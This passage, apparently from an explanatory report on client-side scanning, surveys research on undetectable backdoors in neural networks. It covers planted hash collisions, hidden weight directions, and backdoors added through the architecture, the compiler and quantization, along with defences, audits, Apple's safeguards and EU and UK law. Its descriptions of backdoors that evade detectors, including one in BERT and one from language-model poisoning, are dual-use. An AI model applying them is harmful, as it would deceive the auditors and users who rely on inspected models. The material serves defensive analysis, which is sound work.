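The white-box proof depends on knowing exactly how honestly generated weights are distributed. In random Fourier features, the designer chooses that distribution. Training changes every layer of an ordinary image network, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. Training might also erase a pattern planted in the initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a pattern could survive training.

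The signature theorem covers ordinary networks, but only against inspectors who don't examine the networks' internals. Both theorems are about behavior as $n$ grows, so they don't guarantee that a backdoor in a network of a given size is undetectable.

An inspector with photographs of the target could expose the hidden face recogniser that Jain and colleagues built. Neither construction hides a second task of that kind, and no inspector can produce a valid signature.

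### Planted collisions in an embedding network

The result closest to perceptual hashing concerns networks that produce embeddings. Bogdanov and colleagues consider a network whose first layer multiplies the $n$ pixel values $x$ by a random matrix $A$ to get a shorter list of $m$ numbers. The attacker picks a pattern $z$ made of $+1$s and $-1$s, then draws the rows of $A$ so that they are almost perpendicular to it. As a result,

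$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax.$$

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers with and without the pattern, so the two pictures get nearly the same embedding.

This backdoor is statistically undetectable. Even with unlimited computing power, the rate at which a test flags backdoored networks can exceed its rate for networks without the backdoor by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Finding an equally close collision without knowing $z$ is infeasible if standard lattice problems are hard. In tests with 100 inputs, the planted pattern gave outputs of length around $10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03.

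The theorem requires that the first layer be random and stay fixed during training, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues built such a network for small greyscale images of clothing, and a simple classifier using its embeddings was about 89% accurate. Adding a scaled-up version of the pattern to an image of a boot made it look noisier, but its embedding was still far closer to the original's than the embedding of another boot was.

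That network reduces 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, which guarantees very little. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact calculation for specific sizes to later work.

The owner of the key can only add multiples of one fixed pattern, so they can't use the construction to make a chosen harmless photograph match a listed one. Deep hashes also normally train their first layer. NeuralHash does contain a fixed random matrix, which defines its hyperplanes, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it comes at the end of the network and receives embeddings instead of whole numbers. Generating such a matrix from a public source of randomness would still be an easy precaution.

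### A hidden direction in a trained classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to already trained classifiers. The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether many random lists of numbers vary equally in every direction or slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few positions. Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same problem for a network with a single hidden layer.

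The attacker leaves most of the network alone and changes the fully connected layers at the end, which turn image features into scores for the labels. They pick a hidden direction $s$ and replace some columns $w$ of the weight matrix with

$$\tilde w = w+\eta+\xi s,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise in every position and $\xi$ is a random number. A faint trigger shifts the image features along $s$, and the altered weights carry that shift through to the target label.

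Here "undetectable" means that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a reference copy with the noise $\eta$ but without $\xi s$. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference copy is clean because the noise changes only a vanishing share of its predictions. A detector that flags the backdoored network must then flag clean ones too. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the backdoored network looks like a newly trained one. An inspector with the original file could see that somebody had added noise, which is reason enough to reject the model.

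The table gives average results over ten runs, as percentages. The last column shows attack success after 20 rounds of retraining the final layers on a few hundred clean pictures.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, reference | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 | Over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
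| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | Over 99 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| House numbers | Transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Traffic signs | Transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

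Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did little better than guessing at telling backdoored networks from reference copies. The shares of each that they flagged differed by 12 percentage points on average. This is partly because the detectors were weak, as FeatureRE flagged either every network or none in most settings.

An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could often have detected the backdoor with a simpler test, counting the errors on ordinary pictures. The ResNet-18 networks lost 7 to 9 points of accuracy with the backdoor, while the reference copies lost almost none. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only guarantees that the difference vanishes as the layers get wider. The difference was much smaller in the transformers.

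### Obfuscated networks and poisoned data

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) combines the advantages of the 2022 constructions. Its backdoor stays hidden from people who can read the weights, and seeing it used doesn't help anyone else use it. The method requires honest training to already end with obfuscation, a step that rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can follow how. Choudhary and colleagues consider the required kind of obfuscation impractical. An auditor could also refuse to approve an obfuscated network.

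In all these constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers, the weights or the program. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data can't achieve the same secrecy. If a network can learn from 1,000 labelled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a signature check is, the victim's network won't learn it either. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this.

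But the defender needs examples already marked as triggers, and can't get them by reading the weights. Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who use a secret key to design the poisoned inputs themselves.

### When defence is possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) models the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a correct function and must change its output on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, while leaving almost all other outputs unchanged. The defender receives the function and an input and must judge whether the function's output on that input can be trusted.

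If the function belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples, the defender can query the suspect model on random inputs, where nearly all its answers are correct. The defender then learns a new function from those answers and checks whether it agrees with the model on the doubtful input. With no limit on computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning. When the attacker and defender both have limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of function rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks can in principle represent such functions. The result concerns the worst functions in a class, so some trained image networks may still be defensible.

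A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The paper builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45, the user picks a random number, such as 60, and has the program compute 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The correct results are 87 and 85, which the program then adds to get 72. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. An attacker would gain nothing by sabotaging 27 + 45 specifically, because the user has the program compute randomly chosen sums instead.

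This requires a known mathematical relation between the right answers to different questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for cases where the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Their results require no assumptions about the suspect model. But no such simple formula in the pixel values determines whether a photograph shows a bird or is a copy of another photograph, and nobody has shown how to break either question into random ones.

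Randomised smoothing, which DualShield uses against altered pictures, averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input and can be applied to any image model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this limits the effect of small changes to the input, even if the model is malicious. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the answers on everything near it, so that the noisy copies all give the same wrong answer. A hash that recognises one face would therefore probably still recognise it after smoothing.

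### Backdoors in the architecture

An auditor who could read every weight perfectly would still miss backdoors that lie elsewhere. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) describes backdoors in a network's architecture, meaning the operations it performs and the connections between them. Whoever writes or distributes the design can add or rewire operations so that they respond to a trigger and influence the output.

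According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), cleaning the data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning the network doesn't remove a backdoor built into the network's architecture. A customer who distrusts the supplier's weights and trains the design from scratch therefore still gets the backdoor. In a comparison in *ImpNet* (2022), the attack succeeds 89.1% of the time and lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points.

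The survey also describes attacks that leak or change other users' results. Servers often process several users' inputs in one batch, and the altered operations can pass information between those inputs. This would matter more for a scanner on a company's server than for one on a phone, which checks only its owner's pictures.

An inspector can look for this kind of backdoor by comparing each operation in the file with a trusted published design. A network has far fewer operations than weights, and an extra branch has to appear among them. Rebuilding the network from the trusted design and loading the file's weights into it would leave the branch out.

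### Backdoors in the compiler

Before a phone runs a model, a compiler translates the model file into instructions for a particular processor. *ImpNet* describes a compiler that inserts a backdoor during this translation, even if the training data, architecture and weights have not been tampered with. In tests on image models, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on images without it did not fall.

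The researchers then used a tool for analysing compiled programs to examine an infected copy of BERT, a language model. Its top-level structure chart matched a clean copy's, but the backdoor had added about 600 lines to one 12,000-line part of the program. They conclude that finding the backdoor in the compiled model is generally intractable unless the inspector knows exactly which attack to look for.

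Running the original file and the compiled program on the same ordinary pictures wouldn't expose the backdoor. The inspector can instead compile the audited file with a compiler they trust and have the service distribute the result.

### Backdoors that appear after rounding

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit weights, then round them to 8 or even 4 bits so that the model takes up less space and runs faster. A supplier can prepare the weights so that this rounding activates a backdoor.

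Suppose a trigger activates five inputs to a neuron equally. Four have a weight of 0.06 and one has a weight of −0.24, so their effects cancel. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives four weights of 0.1 and one of −0.2, which add to 0.2, so the trigger now affects the neuron. Real conversions use finer steps but involve many more weights.

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) shows that standard conversion tools can activate a backdoor like this. The attacker trains an ordinary backdoor into the network, then retrains the full-precision version until it stops responding to the trigger, while keeping the backdoor working in the rounded version. A customer who tests the downloaded model thoroughly may find nothing, then activate the backdoor by converting the model.

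In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), Hong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to behave differently once rounded to lower precision. The backdoor trigger worked on 9% to 29% of images at full precision and on 96% to 100% after conversion to 4 bits, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a replication in which the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at 8 bits.

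Current detectors struggle to find backdoors even when they test the converted model. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tried five defences on two networks with ordinary backdoors, which worked both before and after rounding. At full precision, Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors and the other four defences detected neither. After conversion to 8 bits, none of the five defences detected either backdoor, although the triggers still worked more than 99% of the time. Two networks are a very small sample, but the result fits how Neural Cleanse works, since it follows small changes in the output that rounding can hide.

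An inspector who knows the trigger can expose a backdoor of this kind by testing the model before and after conversion. An inspector who doesn't know it may compare the two versions on ordinary pictures and find only harmless rounding differences. Converting the model with a different method might keep the backdoor from appearing, but an attacker can prepare for several methods.

### The audited file and the program on the device

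An auditor normally receives a file containing the architecture and the full-precision weights. Before the model runs on a phone, the developer rounds those weights, compiles the network and combines it with code that resizes pictures and compares hashes. Each step produces something the auditor hasn't seen, and a later update can replace all of it.

NeuralHash can give the same picture slightly different hashes on different hardware, as Ygvar warned, so a few mismatched bits wouldn't prove tampering. An auditor could also mistake a small deliberate change for this kind of error.

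An auditor could detect a substituted model or an extra conversion step by comparing the installed program byte for byte with one built from the audited file. This comparison would miss a backdoor inserted by the compiler if the auditor had used the same compiler, because both programs would contain it. To know what phones are running, the auditor would have to examine the rounded model, compile it with tools they trust, and confirm that the phones have installed exactly that program.

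## Checking a deployed scanning system

Even if an auditor confirms that every phone runs the audited program, someone still has to check what is on the hash list and who sees the matches. Apple designed its 2021 plan so that customers wouldn't have to trust Apple, or any group of organisations under a single government, about either.

### Apple's safeguards

Apple could not inspect the pictures used to make the hash list, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the US that may legally hold them. Apple therefore assumed the list might contain hashes of harmless pictures, either by mistake or because somebody had coerced a curator. It planned to keep only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted independently.

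With each version of its operating systems, Apple would also publish a root hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole encrypted list. Customers could compare the published root hash with the one on their phones to confirm that everyone had the same list. An auditor could visit Apple and check that the list contained only hashes the organisations had in common, without seeing the hashes or the pictures.

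Both surveillance attacks, on a place and on a face, can use altered illegal pictures to get a chosen hash onto the list. The two-jurisdiction rule would stop a government from adding hashes just by ordering its own curator to list them. It might not stop the altered pictures, because curators in two countries could each receive the same file, correctly judge it illegal and list it. Hooda and colleagues added at least 500 entries to watch a place, but watching a face with the dual-purpose hash takes only one. Another drawback of the rule is that it discards every genuine abuse picture that only one organisation has found.

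The published fingerprint would prevent Apple from secretly giving one suspect a different list. It wouldn't reveal a bad entry on everyone's list, and the auditor would find only that both organisations had submitted that entry.

Apple's threshold of 30 matches would protect people who take few pictures. In the 2024 study by Hooda and colleagues, the deep hash (SSCD) flagged an average of 36% of photographs of a watched place after the attacker had added 1,000 entries. At that rate, a visitor would have to upload about 80 photographs of the place before Apple could decrypt any matches. The threshold protects less when the attacker is looking for a person, whose own phone may hold hundreds of suitable portraits.

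Apple's secret second hash is a better defence, because a photograph of a hotel room or a face probably wouldn't also match the altered picture under that hash. Keeping the hash secret makes it harder to attack but also prevents outsiders from checking it.

Apple argued that a harmless picture on the list would have no effect unless somebody also told its reviewers which harmless pictures to flag and coerced them into flagging them. That is a good argument about false reports to NCMEC, but an attacker who wants to watch people needs only the matched pictures, not a report. A law that made Apple forward matches before its own checks would give the attacker those pictures.

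Customers can't inspect the second hash or the human review, because both take place on Apple's side. Apple said that researchers could inspect the code on the phone to confirm that it compared photographs only with the encrypted list. It also said that NeuralHash couldn't look for features of abuse images, such as faces, in other pictures. Researchers can't confirm this second claim by reading the code, because a trained network's behaviour depends on its weights. NeuralHash's low error rate on innocent photographs doesn't confirm it either, since a function built to detect one person would hardly change that rate.

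### Proving what is on the list

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed cryptographic protocols that would let the public check some properties of a scanning system without visiting the company. The protocols can show that outside groups have approved the hash list and that particular lawful content is not on it. They also ensure that users eventually learn of false matches.

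Each group approves the list it has examined by signing it digitally, and anyone can check the signatures. But phones hold only an encrypted version, so a dishonest service could have one list signed and distribute another. The service therefore also has to prove that the encrypted version contains the approved entries. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The researchers' code, citp's *public-verification* (2021), is written for Apple's matching protocol and uses BLS signatures, which several groups can merge into one short signature.

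Apple's protocol also gives a simple example of how a proof of absence can work. It turns each listed hash into a point $h$ on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a secret number $\alpha$, and stores $\alpha h$ on the phone. Nobody can feasibly work out $\alpha$ from the stored values. Suppose a newspaper asks whether a famous protest photograph is on the list. The service publishes $\alpha h$ for that photograph, with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same $\alpha$ as for the list. Anyone can then search the encrypted list for that value to check that the photograph is absent.

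This simple version rules out one exact hash. If a scanner with 96-bit hashes also matched hashes that differed by up to three bits, the service would have to rule out 147,537 hashes for every photograph. The service also can't answer every question, because criminals would ask which of their own pictures were listed, so somebody would first have to confirm that the content was lawful.

Proofs of absence might help people who suspect they are being watched. A journalist could submit five portraits and ask for proof that none of them matches the list. If a dual-purpose hash recognised each portrait two thirds of the time, independently of the others, all five would go unmatched only about once in 240 attempts. In all other cases, the service would have to admit a match or refuse to answer. But the journalist has to suspect something first and show the service the portraits.

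Users can be notified of matches without anyone first suspecting the system. A hotel guest who learned that a scanner had matched photographs of the room would have a reason to complain, and complaints from several guests could expose the attack. The notice might come too late, though, if the attacker needed the hidden function for only a few weeks. A person would still have to decide which matches were false, because cryptography can't determine what a picture shows.

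Scheffler and colleagues consider their protocols practical and efficient. Human review is likely to be the larger burden, because a signature means little unless the group has looked at the pictures, which few organisations are legally allowed to do. Checking the 12.1 million entries that NCMEC had shared by the end of 2025, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 34,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work.

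Even a perfect check of this kind would not flag the picture that activates the hidden function of a dual-purpose hash, because that picture is itself illegal. The signatures and proofs cover only the list, so they don't show whether the hash function has hidden functionality.

### Looking for the hidden target

An auditor could test the hash on many people's photographs and look for anyone whose pictures cluster unusually tightly. Jain and colleagues point out that this auditor would have to know whom to look for. Suppose a model secretly recognises 10 people among a billion, and the auditor tests 8,500 people chosen at random, about as many as Jain and colleagues had in their cleaned collection of face photographs. The chance of including at least one target is

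$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{10^9}\right)^{8500}\approx 0.000085,$$

or less than 1 in 10,000. For an even chance, the auditor would have to test about 69 million people.

The auditor would first have to assemble a labelled collection of those 69 million people's faces, which would itself be a serious threat to privacy. This is a bigger obstacle than computing power, since a graphics card that hashed 1,000 pictures a second would process two photographs of each person in less than two days.

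Testing likely targets helps far more than testing larger numbers of people at random. If all ten targets were among 100,000 journalists, politicians and activists, testing 8,500 of them would include at least one target 59% of the time. This test would still miss an attacker looking for an obscure person.

### Checking how the model was trained

An auditor who examines the training images, labels and code doesn't have to guess the target, and would notice if a hundred different photographs of one person shared a label. However, a supplier could show the auditor a training run with no backdoor and deliver a different model. To rule this out, the auditor has to repeat the run and compare the result with the delivered file.

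An exact comparison requires the same software, the same random numbers and usually the same hardware, because small rounding differences accumulate during training. The service can avoid this problem by using the auditor's retrained model instead of the supplier's.

Retraining a copy-detection model can take little compute. Jain and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 30 hours on two graphics cards, using a million pictures from a public dataset. Apple said it had not trained NeuralHash on CSAM. A supplier of such a hash could therefore publish the training data without publishing anything illegal, although copyright and privacy might still cause difficulties.

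The auditor should also choose the random numbers and check the network that training starts from. Jain and colleagues started with a network pretrained on a large ImageNet collection, rather than entirely random weights. A backdoor in that network might survive the later training. Retraining also wouldn't remove a backdoor that the compiler inserts afterwards.

Of these checks, retraining from published data gives the best protection against a hidden face recogniser, because the supplier no longer controls the weights. It is less useful for a classifier that detects new abuse images. Such a classifier normally has to be trained on illegal pictures, so the public can't obtain the data needed to repeat the training.

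### Comparing matches with another hash

A service can also look for a hidden function while the scanner is running. Whenever the scanner matches a picture to a list entry, the service checks whether an independent hash gives the same match. An edited copy of the listed picture will often match under both hashes, but a new photograph of the target should match only under the dual-purpose hash.

One disagreement is weak evidence, because the independent hash will also miss some genuine copies, but the pattern for each entry is more informative. If the independent hash confirms two thirds of genuine matches, the chance that it confirms none of an entry's ten genuine matches is about 1 in 59,000, so ten unconfirmed matches would justify a closer look. The real odds would be less extreme, because people often pass on the same edited file, and an entry can also attract ordinary false matches.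 The service can run this check without knowing whom or what the attacker is watching.

The phone could be set to report a picture only if both hashes matched. An attacker would then need an altered picture that worked under both hashes, and for face recognition would probably have to control both models. But the scanner would find fewer copies. PDQ found only about half of the edited copies in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, so a scanner that required a PDQ match could find no more than that. Neither surveillance study tested its attack against two hashes.

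*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* suggests adding a detector that learns what illegal material looks like and rejects anything else. This could filter out images of hotel rooms and ordinary portraits, but it would also add another model trained on pictures that outsiders can't see.

### The dispute over scanning

In *Bugs in our pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and 12 other computer scientists (2024) oppose client-side scanning altogether. They accept that cryptography might help people verify some properties of a scan, but argue that users still can't predict or audit what the system searches for. Once scanners are on every device, only policy decisions keep governments from extending the search to other material, and an update could extend it from pictures to text or speech.

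Abelson and colleagues contrast scanning for illegal content, which acts against a device's owner, with antivirus software, which searches the device to protect the owner. An earlier version of their paper, *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), concludes that the law must treat such scanning like wiretapping. They write that Apple used some of the best people in the field and still didn't produce a trustworthy system. They found no design that would substantially help law enforcement without seriously endangering the privacy and security of law-abiding people.

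The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) takes the opposite view. In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments*, it calls upload prevention, which stops known images before they enter an encrypted service, key to preventing their spread while protecting privacy. Without some check before encryption, a service can't recognise even an exact copy of an image that curators have already confirmed as abuse, and every further copy harms the person in it.

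The surveillance experiments support Abelson and colleagues' claim that a scanner can serve another purpose without its users' knowledge. They don't show that every form of upload prevention carries the same risk, because both attacks need somebody to receive the flagged pictures. If a phone blocked a match without reporting it to anyone else, the attacker would learn nothing, and people would notice when their holiday photographs failed to upload. A government could still use such a system for censorship, and the police would lose the reports that many supporters of scanning want.

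### The law in December 2026

The European Union has been debating a regulation on child sexual abuse material since 2022. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December 2026, but *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that they still disagreed on important points. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages voluntarily under temporary rules. The Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, want to make those rules permanent. Parliament opposes this and wants mandatory detection orders aimed at suspects instead.

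The Irish presidency of the Council has also proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning.

The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reported on the scientists' open letter on 1 December. The signatories support Parliament's position that only a judicial authority should be able to identify whose messages are searched. They warn that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people, and say they know of no workable system that avoids these problems.

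In Britain, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November extends its recommendation to use hash matching for CSAM to more services and makes clear that it covers pornography sites where users share content. It also recommends hash matching for terrorist content and asks certain services to use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. These measures must still go through the parliamentary process. In May, Ofcom had decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. The IWF welcomed the November decision and said in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that its evidence had helped shape the rules.

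None of these rules appears to require a specific test for hidden functions. Ofcom's announcement of its November decisions doesn't mention one. The European Commission's original proposal comes closest, because it would forbid detection technology that can extract more information than detection strictly needs. A dual-purpose hash would break that rule, but someone would have to discover the hidden function before the rule could be enforced.

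The proposal also says that the technology must be "sufficiently reliable" and keep errors as low as possible. In Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, Vera Wilde objects that this sentence applies equally to known images, new images and attempts to groom children. Independent researchers can't even test the tools for known images on the real CSAM database and have to use substitutes. Better error tests still wouldn't reliably reveal hidden functions. The dual-purpose models that Jain and colleagues built would probably have passed such tests, because their overall error rates were about the same as those of ordinary models.
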